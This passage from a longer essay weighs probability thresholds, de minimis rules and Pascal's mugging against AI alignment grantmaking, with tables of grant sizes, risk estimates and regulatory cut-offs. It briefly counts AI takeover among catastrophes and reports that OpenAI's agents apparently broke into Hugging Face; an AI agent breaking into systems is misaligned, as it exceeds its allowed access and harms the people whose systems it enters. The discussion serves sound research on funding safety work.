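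A threshold can distort this subtraction. Suppose a larger grant has a 1.5-in-10-million chance of averting the catastrophe and a 0.9-in-10-million chance of causing one, for a net benefit of 0.6 in 10 million. Under State Discounting, with averting and causing as separate states and a threshold of one in 10 million, the officer counts the first chance in full and ignores the second, so she values the grant at two and a half times its worth. Baseline Tail Discounting gives a closer value here, 0.5 in 10 million, but it also ignores the harm entirely. Under either rule, a funder can approve a grant partly because its dangers are slightly too improbable to count. Subtracting first and then applying the threshold to the difference avoids this problem, but it would reject this grant. It would also treat a project with large, nearly equal chances of saving and destroying the world as if it did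 nothing.

### An estimate for $1 billion

The most widely used estimate of what alignment spending can achieve comes from *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), which argues that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill admit that there is no hard quantitative evidence for such a figure, and they try to choose numbers that few people would call optimistic.

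They report that expert judgment tends to put the probability of an existential catastrophe from artificial superintelligence at 1% to 10%. The median estimate was 5% in both a survey of 352 leading AI researchers, published in 2018, and an earlier survey at a conference on global catastrophic risks. The conference may have attracted people who were already worried, though this is less of a problem for the survey of AI researchers. They conclude that even a highly conservative assessment would put the chance at 0.1% or more over the coming century. They count some outcomes that don't kill everyone as catastrophes, including a takeover by AI systems and a dictator using such systems to stay in power indefinitely.

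The next step is a guess about money. They suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in at least 1% of the scenarios where it would otherwise happen. Multiplying the two gives

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 per $1 billion

If the effect is proportional to the money, $10,000 buys a hundred-thousandth of that, or 1 in 10 billion. Kosonen uses this figure for Shivani. A $100,000 grant buys 1 in 1 billion, the same as the foundation's grant.

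*Paper summary*, an EA Forum account of Greaves and MacAskill's argument, uses the $1 billion version to explain why critics might find the argument fanatical. The money could almost certainly help many people in the near term, so spending it on a 1-in-100,000 chance can look reckless. Greaves and MacAskill regard this as one of the most pressing objections. They reply, among other things, that rejecting fanaticism also has implausible consequences. However, accepting these odds would not by itself make a funder a fanatic.

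The weakest part of the calculation is the assumption that $1 billion would avert 1% of the risk. Researchers can at least survey experts about the size of the risk, but they have no comparable case from which to estimate how much of it the money would avert. The calculation also has no separate term for catastrophes that the money might cause, so the 1% has to be a net figure, and someone who thinks such catastrophes are a serious possibility may want a lower one.

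With risk r and spending S, the linear estimate is

d = r × 0.01 × S ÷ $1 billion

Setting d equal to a threshold gives the amount at which alignment spending begins to count. The table lists this amount for the conservative 0.1%, the survey median of 5%, and the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 estimate of a 10% existential risk from unaligned AI over a century.

| Threshold | Spending needed at 0.1% risk | At 5% risk | At 10% risk |
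|---|---|---|---|
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | 5 cents | 0.1 cents | 0.05 cents |
| Tarsney: about 1 in 1 billion | $100,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| The foundation: 1 in 10 million | $10 million | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | $100 million | $2 million | $1 million |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | $690 million | $14 million | $6.9 million |
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $200 million | $100 million |

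Monton's threshold gives almost nobody a reason to turn down an alignment grant, since any grant over five cents passes even at the conservative risk estimate. Buffon's threshold rules out a $1 billion programme at the conservative estimate but allows it at 5%. For thresholds between these two, the risk estimate matters as much as the threshold. The officer who rejected a thousand $100,000 grants at a 0.1% risk should be close to accepting them one by one at a 10% risk, even if she applies the same threshold in the same way.

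Work on other dangers fares much worse. Greaves and MacAskill take a 1-in-22,000 risk that a pandemic causes extinction in the next century, and suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would reduce it by 1%. The whole programme would then have about a 1-in-2.2-million chance of preventing extinction, so a government that ignored everything below one in a million would have to ignore this benefit. Stronger health systems would also save lives in ordinary epidemics. Alignment spending does better in the table mainly because Greaves and MacAskill assume that $1 billion can buy the same 1% reduction for AI that costs $250 billion for pandemics. Their pandemic figure is deliberately pessimistic about cost, and they have a reason to treat AI as the cheaper problem, since hardly anyone was working on it in 2021, but a 250-fold difference is a lot to base on judgment.

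### Where the straight line fails

Greaves and MacAskill consider objections to the step from $1 billion to $10,000. One is that an individual donor cannot contribute to this work. They reply that several of the organisations involved accept donations of any size and would expand with more funding. Another is that returns increase with scale, so small sums achieve less than their proportional share. They think this is possible but that diminishing returns are much more likely, because sensible funders pay for the best projects first and economists have observed diminishing returns in many fields.

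If returns diminish, the table underestimates the chance that small amounts of spending avert the catastrophe and overestimates it for large amounts. Suppose, for example, that the reduction in risk grows with the square root of spending, so that quadrupling spending doubles the reduction, and that $1 billion still averts 1% of a 0.1% risk. The first $100,000 would then have a 1-in-10-million chance of averting the catastrophe, a hundred times the linear estimate. Reaching a one-in-a-million chance would take $10 million instead of $100 million, but reaching Buffon's threshold would take $100 billion instead of $10 billion.

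A new grant's chance of success depends on how much others have already spent. On the same curve, a $100,000 grant that follows $10 billion of earlier spending has a chance of about 1 in 6 billion. An identical project could therefore have passed the officer's test as the first grant in the field and fail it by a factor of more than 600 today. On these assumptions the later grant really would do less, so the different result is not a defect in the threshold rule. But a funder cannot apply the average effect of a large budget to the next application.

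Spending also cannot avert more risk than exists, so d can never exceed r. If the risk is 0.1%, a funder who ignores probabilities below Bernoulli's 1/32 from the coin game should ignore alignment research even if it were certain to solve the problem. With a 5% risk, the linear formula reaches 1/32 at $62.5 billion, but that would mean removing more than three-fifths of the risk, and it is unreasonable to expect the formula to hold that far.

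A five-cent gift can have a small chance of averting the catastrophe, even though nobody can run an experiment with five cents and the gift will usually change nothing. Suppose an organisation hires a researcher for each $100,000 it raises, and nobody knows how close it is to the next $100,000. Five cents then has a one-in-two-million chance of leading to another hire. If the extra researcher has a one-in-a-billion chance of averting the catastrophe, the gift has a 1-in-2-quadrillion chance, which matches the linear estimate. The linear estimate can therefore hold even when only whole hires make a difference, as long as the donor does not know how close the organisation is to its next one. If she does know, for instance because the organisation has already closed its recruitment for the year, her five cents may have no chance at all.

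### Spending in 2025 and 2026

The sums in the table looked very large compared with actual spending when Greaves and MacAskill wrote. They called work on the safety of superintelligence "extremely neglected" and reported that the Open Philanthropy Project, the only major foundation with a key focus on it, was spending less than $30 million a year. At the conservative rate, $30 million has about a 1 in 3.3 million chance of success.

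Single organisations now receive more than that. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. That total covers all their causes, and global health has received the largest share of their giving so far, so their spending on AI must be well below it. Stan also describes possible future funding of $40 billion a year, which depends on two AI companies listing their shares.

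| Spending | Chance at 0.1% risk | Chance at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| The foundation's grant, $100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20 million |
| Redwood Research's grant, $36 million | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 56,000 |
| Tuna and Moskovitz's giving to all causes, fiscal 2025, $600 million | 1 in 170,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| The possible next wave, $40 billion a year | 1 in 2,500 | 1 in 50 |

The third row is an upper limit because it assumes the couple spent the whole amount on alignment. Even then, at the conservative risk estimate, a year of their giving would fall just short of Condorcet's threshold. The $36 million grant passes Condorcet's threshold at 5% risk but misses the one-in-a-million threshold at 0.1%. A single grant can therefore pass one of the stricter historical thresholds, but only if one accepts the higher risk estimate.

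The last row needs the most caution. At 5% risk, the linear formula implies that one year's spending removes 40% of the danger, which is hard to believe of any field that had to grow so fast. On the square-root curve, $40 billion removes about 6% of the danger. The chance that the spending averts the danger is then roughly 1 in 16,000 at the conservative risk, which is below Buffon's threshold, and 1 in 320 at the survey median, which is well above it.

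The $40 billion is also uncertain. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, reports that Anthropic has since gone public, but he also asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading developers will lose about 80% of their value within two years. One person he consulted mentioned an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and other large funders are heavily exposed to AI as well. Forbes India estimated in late 2025 that the couple's stake in Anthropic, which they have moved into a nonprofit vehicle, was worth $500 million. If the $40 billion fell by 80% along with the companies' value, it would shrink to $8 billion, and its chance at the conservative linear rate would drop from 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 12,500, which is below Buffon's threshold.

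The spending figures are recent, but the risk estimates and the 1% date from 2021 or earlier, so they don't account for the AI systems companies have built since. It isn't obvious whether an update would raise or lower them. The next $1 billion probably achieves less than the first, because funders have already paid for many of the best projects. But researchers can now study systems much closer to the ones they worry about, and a group that investigates a real break-in may find it easier to get developers to adopt its advice. The chances in the table are proportional to the risk estimate. At 20%, each is four times its value at 5%, and reaching any threshold takes a quarter of the spending.

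### One-in-a-million chances in ordinary safety work

Gregory Lewis, in *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, argues that people should not worry about Pascal's mugging at odds of one in a million or better, because societies routinely spend money and effort on risks this small and most people call this prudent. Some regulators also ignore risks below one in a million. Lewis does not claim that every smaller chance is negligible, but he considers 1 in 10 billion "reasonably pascalian". That is also the conservative figure for Shivani's $10,000.

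Aviation is his main example. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 flight hours, so he puts the risk of engine failure on a typical flight at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Airliners can fly on their remaining engine, and pilots practise for engine failure and review a plan for it before each take-off. As a result, engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. A single pre-take-off briefing reduces the probability of a fatal crash by far less than that, since a pilot who skipped it would probably cope anyway. Yet people don't think a pilot is foolish to prepare carefully for an engine failure she will probably never experience.

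This is good evidence that people do not, and should not, ignore a contribution just because it is tiny. But airlines repeat the precaution on millions of flights. If a briefing averts one crash in every 100 million flights, and airlines make 10 million flights a year, the practice will avert about three crashes in thirty years, with about a 95% chance of averting at least one. Someone who applied a threshold to the whole practice would keep it. An alignment grant is also a small part of a larger effort, but at the conservative rate even $1 billion has only a 1-in-100,000 chance of making the difference. The analogy is better for people who think the whole field has a good chance of success.

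Asteroid defence is closer to the alignment case because it concerns a single disaster that may never come. Lewis puts the rate of impacts by a "planet killer" at between one in a million and one in 10 million per century, and says most people are glad that somebody is working on the problem. But the chance that this work prevents a disaster is much smaller than the chance of an impact. Greaves and MacAskill use a 1-in-150-million chance that an asteroid at least 10 kilometres across hits the Earth in the next century, a 1% chance that the impact would cause extinction, and a 5% reduction in that risk if astronomers saw it coming. Finding the remaining asteroids of that size would cost up to $1.2 billion and, on these figures, have about a 1-in-300-billion chance of preventing extinction, which is 300,000 times smaller than one in a million.

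Approval of asteroid defence doesn't show that people knowingly accept a 1-in-300-billion chance of preventing extinction, which is much longer odds than Lewis needs. They may have the wrong probability in mind, like those who defend an alignment grant by citing the risk of catastrophe. They may also care about smaller asteroids, which hit the Earth more often and could destroy a city.

Lewis points out that the size of a risk depends on how someone divides it up. He estimates that a person in Britain who crosses a road without looking has about an 8-in-a-million chance of serious injury. Someone who did this once a day for eighty years would have about a one-in-five chance. He therefore loosens his rule and suggests that a risk is worth taking seriously if it reaches one in a million on at least one reasonable way of dividing it. At the conservative rate, the foundation's $100,000 grant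 meets this test if it is reasonable to assess the foundation's $100 million budget as a whole. Lewis does not say what makes a division reasonable, and the officer could object that her job is to assess applications one at a time.

The argument from everyday precautions is much weaker for small donations. A threshold could rule out a $5 gift for alignment without also ruling out seat belts and safer nuclear reactors. At the conservative rate, $5 has a chance of 1 in 20 trillion, which is 160 million times smaller than the chance of injury from a single careless crossing, so a threshold could easily fall between the two. A donor would have to give $800 million to match the crossing, or $16 million at 5% risk. To use the comparison, small donors have to count their gifts together with other people's or divide the precaution into much smaller parts than anyone normally would.

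Several commenters on Lewis's post think he has missed what bothers people. Engineers know how often engines fail and astronomers can count asteroids, but the chance that a year of alignment research prevents a catastrophe comes from multiplying several rough guesses. One commenter mentions five quantities, each uncertain by a factor of ten. Another proposes that a tiny probability is troubling only if it lacks solid support, so a well-grounded chance of one in a trillion would be fine.

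Lewis agrees that weak evidence matters, but thinks someone who finds the AI risk estimates outlandish should lower them, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then take the result at face value. This seems better than a separate rule for poorly supported estimates, because it treats the strength of the evidence as a matter of degree. Lowering the estimates can also change the answer a great deal. If a funder starts with a 5% risk and then cuts the estimated effect of her money by a factor of a hundred, the spending needed to reach one in a million rises from $2 million to $200 million, twice the foundation's budget.

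## Testing each grant or testing everything together

Lewis leaves open which ways of dividing a risk are reasonable. Lundgren and Stefánsson argue that a threshold goes wrong however people divide the risks.

*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a 1986 chapter that draws on a conference paper by C. Whipple, illustrates the problem with a hazard that gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying every year. Among 1,000 people, the hazard would cause one death per thousand years on average. Across the United States, which then had 230 million people, it would kill about 230 people a year. If the country were divided into 230,000 towns of 1,000 people, each town council could truthfully say that the hazard would almost certainly kill nobody in its town in a given year. But if every council ignored the hazard for that reason, about 230 people would still die that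 year.

### Why both levels cause trouble

Lundgren and Stefánsson first argue that no single threshold suits every situation, because the right one depends on context, including the number of people at risk. The philosopher Martin Peterson had written that nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of one in a trillion is negligible. They reply that in a world of 10²⁰ people, that risk would kill 100 million. But a community of 100 people might sensibly ignore a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, since it would probably kill none of them.

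The same hazard can be negligible in every town and serious in the country as a whole. If each council applies the threshold only to the risk in its own town, they all ignore a hazard that will almost certainly kill someone in the country. Lundgren and Stefánsson think this defeats the purpose of a threshold, which is to let people disregard things that almost certainly won't make any difference.

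Global application avoids this result by testing the combined risk to everybody. Lundgren and Stefánsson object that ordinary people can't do this. A regulator who wants to know whether a new chemical's risk is negligible would have to consider everyone alive, everyone who will encounter the chemical later, and the other chemicals that companies will introduce in the meantime. Even a perfect reasoner could not do this without predicting the future. If the regulator may instead apply the threshold at whichever level she likes, she can reach contradictory conclusions about the same chemical.

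Applying a threshold globally requires more forecasts than calculating expected value does, although every method of managing risk requires some. A chemical expected to kill ten people adds ten expected deaths regardless of which other chemicals are on the market, unless they interact. A regulator who applies a threshold globally also has to know whether the other chemicals push the total risk above the threshold.

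Aven and Seif (2022), in *On the foundation and use of the de minimis principle*, argue that discussions of the principle have relied too much on probabilities alone, and they also consider how uncertain those probabilities are. For example, one coin may be known to be fair, while another has either two heads or two tails, and nobody knows which. We would assign both a 50% probability of landing heads, but the first estimate rests on much better knowledge. Someone might therefore ignore a small risk only if there is good evidence that it is small. Aven and Seif defend the principle as a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice".

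Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022), in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?*, respond by clarifying the original dilemma. They had already argued in an earlier paper that the problem arises at every level of uncertainty for which someone sets a threshold. This seems right. Excellent evidence that a hazard gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of dying makes the 230 deaths more certain, but it doesn't show whether the council or the national government should do the calculation. A requirement for good evidence could usefully stop people from dismissing risks they don't understand, but that addresses a different objection.

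### Splitting and merging a research programme

The foundation's $100 million programme has the same structure. With the threshold still at one in 10 million, the programme passes as a whole and each of its thousand grants fails. The foundation could change this result without changing any of the research, simply by putting more projects into each award:

| Number of equal awards | Size of each | Chance of each averting the catastrophe | Does each count? | Share of the benefit kept under Baseline Tail Discounting |
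|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | 1 in 1 million | Yes | 90% |
| 2 | $50 million | 1 in 2 million | Yes | 80% |
| 5 | $20 million | 1 in 5 million | Yes | 50% |
| 10 | $10 million | 1 in 10 million | Only just | 0% |
| 20 | $5 million | 1 in 20 million | No | 0% |
| 1,000 | $100,000 | 1 in 1 billion | No | 0% |

The fourth column assumes State Discounting with the three-column table. Under Baseline Tail Discounting, an evaluator who assesses n equal awards separately subtracts t from the chance of each, so the total benefit comes to about

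(d − nt)V

where d is the chance for the whole programme. Every extra award costs another tenth of the programme's value until nothing is left. Baseline Tail Discounting deals well with a catastrophe that people describe in two million ways, but it has no protection against a budget that arrives in a thousand envelopes.

A probability threshold gives people who impose risks and people who apply for grants opposite incentives. A company that wants to release a hazardous substance gains by presenting the risk in small pieces, each too unlikely to count, whereas a research group gains by submitting one large application with its collaborators. If the foundation announced its threshold, it could expect fewer, larger applications, some with projects added only to raise the combined chance of success above the threshold.

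Testing each grant separately looks less absurd for this programme than it does for the towns. The councils ignore deaths that are practically certain, whereas the officer who rejects all thousand grants gives up a one-in-a-million chance of averting the catastrophe. The number of people who would benefit doesn't raise that chance. The catastrophe would kill everyone at once, so a project that protects eight billion people from it is no more likely to succeed than one that protects a single person. But the programme becomes more like the towns' case as its combined chance of success grows. At a 5% risk and the linear rate, a $100,000 grant has a 1-in-20-million chance of averting the catastrophe, so the officer would still reject it. Together, 400,000 such grants would cost $40 billion and have a one-in-50 chance, which many people would consider a serious prospect, yet the officer would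 reject every one of them.

The foundation also needs to know less than a regulator does, at least when it wants to approve the money. A regulator has to know the total risk before she can declare it negligible, whereas the foundation only needs a lower bound showing that the total chance of success is not negligible. If its own grants have a one-in-a-million chance, adding other people's work can only raise the combined figure, provided that work does no harm. A funder who wants to dismiss alignment research because the entire field's chance is below the threshold needs the full global estimate, with all the difficulties Lundgren and Stefánsson describe.

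### What risk regulators do

Regulators have practical reasons for wanting a cut-off. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* explains that laboratories had learned to detect substances at parts per billion or per trillion, which nobody could have done a decade earlier. Agencies then had far more potential hazards than they could study. A threshold let them concentrate on the larger hazards and let companies know what they had to achieve to avoid regulation.

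The most familiar cut-off is a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, gives examples from American agencies, and they differ a good deal in whose risk they measure:

| Agency and subject | Whose risk | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency, cancer-causing air pollutants | The most exposed person, over a lifetime | 1 in 1 million |
| Environmental Protection Agency, inactive waste sites | Someone with the highest reasonable exposure, over a lifetime | 1 in 1 million |
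| Food and Drug Administration, some cancer-causing food additives | A consumer at the 90th percentile, over a lifetime | 1 in 1 million |
| Occupational Safety and Health Administration, workplace carcinogens | A worker exposed for a whole career | Well below 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reactor accidents | An average person near the plant, each year | 1 in 2 million |

These tests usually apply the cut-off to the increase in risk that the hazard causes. If Jim has a 1% chance of cancer without a toxin and a 1.01% chance with it, the increase is 1 in 10,000. This increase is closely related to the difference-making probability, but it concerns harm.

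None of the cut-offs in the table depends on the number of people at risk. They treat a factory that exposes ten neighbours to a one-in-a-million risk the same as a food additive that exposes the whole country to that risk, even though only the additive is likely to kill anyone.

A theory of rights might give a moral reason to look at one person at a time. On such a theory, people may be wronged individually, and the idea that I wrong you only if I expose you to more than a trivial risk has some appeal. Adler rejects this idea. Suppose I play Russian roulette with you, for thrills, using a bomb with a one-in-10-million chance of exploding. If the bomb kills you, it would be strange to say that I haven't wronged you because the risk was so small. He thinks a theory of rights does better to weigh the benefits of a risky action than to exempt the action because harm is improbable.

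Even if Adler is wrong about this, the argument would not apply to grants. A person is a natural unit for someone who cares about rights, because each person has a separate life to lose. The foundation's thousand grants all protect the same people from the same catastrophe, and the work is divided into separate grants according to the application forms.

Adler's broader claim is that a perfectly rational official with unlimited time would have no use for a cut-off. For any outcome O and any policy, expected social welfare is

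P(O) × (expected welfare if O happens) + (1 − P(O)) × (expected welfare if it doesn't)

The formula is the same for every value of P(O). An unlikely outcome gets less weight, but its weight does not drop to zero below some threshold. This will not persuade someone like Monton, who rejects expected utility for tiny probabilities. But it shows that people who accept expected utility, as most regulators' economists do, can defend a threshold only as a shortcut.

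A probability cut-off may be worthwhile as a shortcut, because an agency can save money by doing a quick test first and a full analysis only if the risk exceeds the cut-off. But Adler warns that many outcomes can each fall below the cut-off while their combined probability is substantial, and the shortcut may then give a very different answer from the full analysis. He also finds no good method for deciding which shortcuts are worth taking, since an official would have to do the full analysis to work out whether a shortcut loses too much accuracy.

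Using a probability threshold saves a grant officer especially little time. She has to estimate a project's probability of making a difference before she can compare it with the threshold, and that estimate is most of the work. Multiplying the probability by the value of averting the catastrophe takes a few more seconds, and that value is the same for every application. Requiring a one-page proposal before a full one would save her much more time.

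### Accumulation and shared allowances

In *An Analysis of the de minimis Strategy for Risk Management*, Mumpower (1986) thinks that a cut-off will usually be helpful or at least harmless, but that in some circumstances the risk people face may end up far above the official level. Suppose an agency exempts fifty substances a year, each with a lifetime risk just under one in a million. After twenty years, someone exposed to all thousand would have a risk of nearly 1 in 1,000, although every exemption looked reasonable when the agency granted it. Mumpower concludes that people should judge such a strategy by the whole portfolio of risks that would build up under it over time. An agency can attempt this test of the policy with rough forecasts, without doing a global calculation each time a new substance arrives.

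*Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* distinguishes between exposure to one substance by several routes and exposure to many substances. A single pesticide may reach someone through water, air and several foods, but one or two of these routes usually account for most of the exposure, so the total is unlikely to be more than several times the largest part. Exposure to many substances is a bigger problem. Drinking water might contain hundreds of chemicals, each with an annual cancer risk of at most one in 10 million. Three hundred at that level would add up to a risk of 3 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.2% over seventy years.

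One response is to set a lower cut-off where there are more sources. The chapter reports that the Food and Drug Administration's criteria for additives take accumulation into account, and that proposed cut-offs for radiation tend to be higher because people encounter far fewer sources of radiation than food additives. Setting the cut-off for one source then requires at least a rough idea of how much total risk is tolerable.

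Aircraft certification makes the calculation explicit. The standard guidance on aircraft systems starts with a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributes roughly a tenth of these to system failures. It therefore sets a target of one in 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. It then assumes that an airliner has about a hundred ways in which a system failure could be catastrophic, and divides the target equally among them:

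1 in 10 million ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour for each

The figure of one hundred is openly arbitrary, and an aircraft with a thousand such failure conditions could meet the limit for each and still exceed the overall target tenfold. But an engineer can design a part to a limit of one in a billion without analysing the whole aircraft, because somebody else has considered the total. Unlike a discounting threshold, the limit also doesn't require her to ignore anything, since she has to estimate the probability of a failure to show that it is acceptable.

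The French mathematician Émile Borel similarly adjusted his threshold for the number of people. According to the TalkOrigins Archive, he started in *Probability and Life* with the risk of dying in Paris traffic, about one in a million, and treated events of that probability as negligible on a "human scale". He then multiplied this by one in a billion, to allow for the world's population, and got 1 in 10¹⁵ for the "terrestrial scale". If a billion people each face a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of an event, the probability that it happens to any of them is about one in a million, the same as the human threshold.

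Only that step depends on population. Borel based his "cosmic" threshold of 1 in 10⁵⁰ on the number of visible stars and the number of observations people could make of them, then set it far below the resulting figure. He was also asking when people can be practically certain that an event won't happen, and he stressed that the answer depends on the circumstances.

Borel divided by the population because a larger population gives an unlikely accident more opportunities to happen to somebody. A grant doesn't get more opportunities to work because more people would benefit, so the relevant number for research is the number of attempts. Applying the terrestrial threshold to an alignment grant because an AI catastrophe concerns everyone on Earth would therefore misapply his reasoning. A grant with a one-in-a-billion chance of working would exceed that threshold by a factor of a million.

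A funder could copy the aircraft rule by dividing the threshold among its grants in proportion to their cost. If B is the budget and c is the cost of a grant, the grant counts if

d ≥ t × c ÷ B

For the foundation, the right-hand side is 1 in 10 million × $100,000 ÷ $100 million, or 1 in 10 billion. The grant's chance of 1 in a billion is ten times that, so the officer and the board now agree. Halving the grant also halves the chance it needs, so nobody gains by splitting or merging applications.

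Sharing out the threshold is an improvement because it makes the tests of single grants consistent with the test of the total, but it changes what the threshold does. Dividing both sides by c gives d/c ≥ t/B, a minimum chance of success per dollar. The foundation would now reject a grant for being poor value, as an expected-value maximiser would, rather than for being improbable. The result also still depends on B, so somebody has to decide what the total is. A foundation with $5 million would need a chance of one in 500 million from the same $100,000 grant, and would turn it down.

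### What could favour one unit over another

The right unit to test might depend on who makes the decision, what that person can refuse separately, and which pieces of work share a goal. These considerations do not all lead to the same choice.

Testing each grant fits how the officer makes decisions, because she can approve or reject each application separately. But if being separately refusable makes something the right unit, a grant is too large. She could also fund one researcher fewer, or one year instead of three, or even withhold a single dollar. At the conservative rate, a dollar has a chance of 1 in 100 trillion, so almost any threshold would exclude it.

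Being able to refuse awards separately is also a problem for anyone who prefers to test larger units. Suppose the board approves the whole programme, and the treasurer then proposes to cancel one award. This would save $100,000 and give up a one-in-a-billion chance, which the board has agreed to ignore. If the board considers the proposal by itself, it should accept, and it should accept the next 999 proposals as well. To keep the programme, it has to treat each proposal as part of the larger decision, even though it could cancel one award and leave the rest alone.

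The case for testing an agenda as a whole is strongest when its projects cannot work without each other. One team might develop a method for detecting deception in AI systems, another might build tests of whether it works, and a third might persuade developers to adopt it. If all three are necessary, funding only one or two achieves nothing, so it makes sense to assess them together under any theory, with or without a threshold. In most agendas, the projects depend on each other less. Researchers can describe work on the internal workings of neural networks as one line of research or as five, and usually nobody has the authority to approve or reject all of it.

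Of the four units, a funder is the largest with a decision-maker, because its board controls a single budget. But organisations divide money for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Twenty foundations with $5 million each would all fall below the threshold, each having a one in 20 million chance of saving humanity. If they merged into one foundation with the same staff and grants, it would pass. Someone who thinks that such a chance can be too small to matter will find it hard to explain why this should depend on legal structure.

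A funder that tests its grants together should group only those with the same goal. A foundation that supports both malaria nets and alignment research is almost certain to save some lives, but that isn't evidence of whether the alignment grants have a worthwhile chance of success.

A shared goal also keeps Pascal's mugger out of the portfolio. Suppose he asks the foundation for $10 and promises to avert the AI catastrophe by magic, at odds of one in 10 quadrillion. The programme as a whole is above the threshold, so the board no longer has a rule against small chances within it. But the mugger can't raise his offer, because the prize is the same eight billion lives for every applicant. He costs $12.5 million per expected life, compared with $12,500 for an ordinary grant, so the board can refuse him on cost alone. This works only while the board keeps the goal fixed. If he may also promise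 to save any number of future people, he can again offer more expected lives per dollar than any other applicant.

The field best fits the idea of a shared goal, and its total stays the same when foundations merge. But no one makes decisions for the whole field, so a funder that tests the field's combined chance is using a number that mostly reflects money it doesn't control. The field's boundaries are also uncertain. Work on computer security or international agreements might help prevent an AI catastrophe, and including enough of it can push almost any total above the threshold.

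If a threshold has to apply somewhere, the part of a funder's budget that serves one goal seems the best choice of the four. It matches a decision that somebody can make, it does not depend on how applicants package their work, and it keeps the stakes the same for every project. But these are reasons of organisational convenience, and they do not show that a chance of one in 20 million becomes more important when another foundation closes and transfers its money to the funder.

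### Where funders make the decision

Large funders tend to describe success at the level of the portfolio but choose projects one by one. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). In his 2016 essay *Hits-based Giving*, he wrote that the organization would support work with more than a 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough, because a few enormous successes could make up for many disappointments. His argument is a reason not to judge the portfolio by how many of its grants fail.

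The 10% figure is not evidence that the organisation accepts one-in-a-billion chances, or that it has a threshold below 10%. A project with a 10% chance of success is 100 million times more likely to succeed than the foundation's grant is to avert a catastrophe. The figure is also closer to s, the chance that a project finds something useful, than to d.

In February 2025, Open Philanthropy invited proposals for technical research on AI safety. It expected to spend about $40 million, listed 21 research areas, and asked each group to apply separately, so the programme had three levels: the whole budget, the research areas and the individual applications. At the conservative linear rate, $40 million has about a 1-in-2.5-million chance of averting the catastrophe, which is above the imaginary foundation's threshold. If the money were split equally, each research area would get about $1.9 million,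 with a 1-in-52-million chance, which is below the threshold. At a 5% risk, both amounts would pass.

The Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025, can be treated as one funder or as several. It began with £15 million from governments, companies and charities, and offered up to £1 million per project. The whole fund, worth roughly $20 million, would pass the same threshold, with about a 1-in-5-million chance at the conservative rate. Any partner that contributed less than $10 million would fail if it counted only its own share, and every project the fund supported would fail on its own.

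## When many small bets add up

The Alignment Project's fund reaches a 1-in-5-million chance only if the chances of its separate projects add up, and the same is true of the foundation's thousand grants. If each grant has a one-in-a-billion chance and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in a million. That chance stays at one in a billion if the grants would all succeed or all fail together. In general, the chance that at least one bet succeeds is no lower than the chance of the best bet and no higher than the sum of all their chances. Where it falls in that range depends on how much the bets tend to succeed or fail together.

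### How many bets it takes

Suppose n projects each have a chance p of success, and learning how one turned out would tell us nothing about the others. One project fails with probability 1 − p, so all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

When np is small, P is very close to np, because two successes are so unlikely that counting them twice makes hardly any difference. Setting P equal to a threshold t gives the number of bets needed to pass it:

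n = ln(1 − t) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ t ÷ p

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the approximation holds when t and p are both small. If t is one in 10 million and p is one in a billion, the foundation needs about 100 grants, which cost $10 million.

A portfolio can pass the threshold and still be very unlikely to succeed. For an even chance of at least one success, the foundation would need about 0.69 ÷ p grants, or 690 million grants of this kind. That is almost seven million times as many as it needs to pass its threshold.

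| Independent grants at 1 in 1 billion | Cost at $100,000 each | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | $100 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 10 million | $1 trillion | 1% |
| 100 million | $10 trillion | 9.5% |
| 690 million | $69 trillion | 50% |
| 3 billion | $300 trillion | 95% |

The board that approves a thousand grants can be 99.9999% sure that they will avert nothing, even though the programme passes the threshold. Passing means only that the programme's chance of success is not small enough to ignore under that threshold. This should be little comfort to someone who adopted a threshold because she dislikes spending money that will almost certainly be wasted.

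Small probabilities can add up to more than the formula allows if the bets exclude one another, like tickets in a raffle where exactly one must win. In a LessWrong post, *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, a stranger in a dark alley claims that he can make God's coin land heads and send everyone to heaven in return for a wallet, and the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a "bajillion". A commenter replies that the worry about muggings disappears if there are a bajillion such actions and their tiny effects add up to a guaranteed result, since refusing every one would then send everyone to hell for no good reason.

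That seems right about the commenter's case, but it depends heavily on the guarantee of at least one success. If the bajillion actions were independent, the chance of at least one success would be about 63%, but if they all consisted of handing wallets to the same stranger because of the same story, the chance would still be one in a bajillion.

### When every bet depends on the same fact

A shared condition is a fact on which the success of many projects depends at once. Let q be the probability that it holds. If it doesn't hold, every project fails. If it does, each project succeeds independently with probability p ÷ q, which keeps its overall chance at p. The combined chance becomes

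P = q[1 − (1 − p/q)ⁿ]

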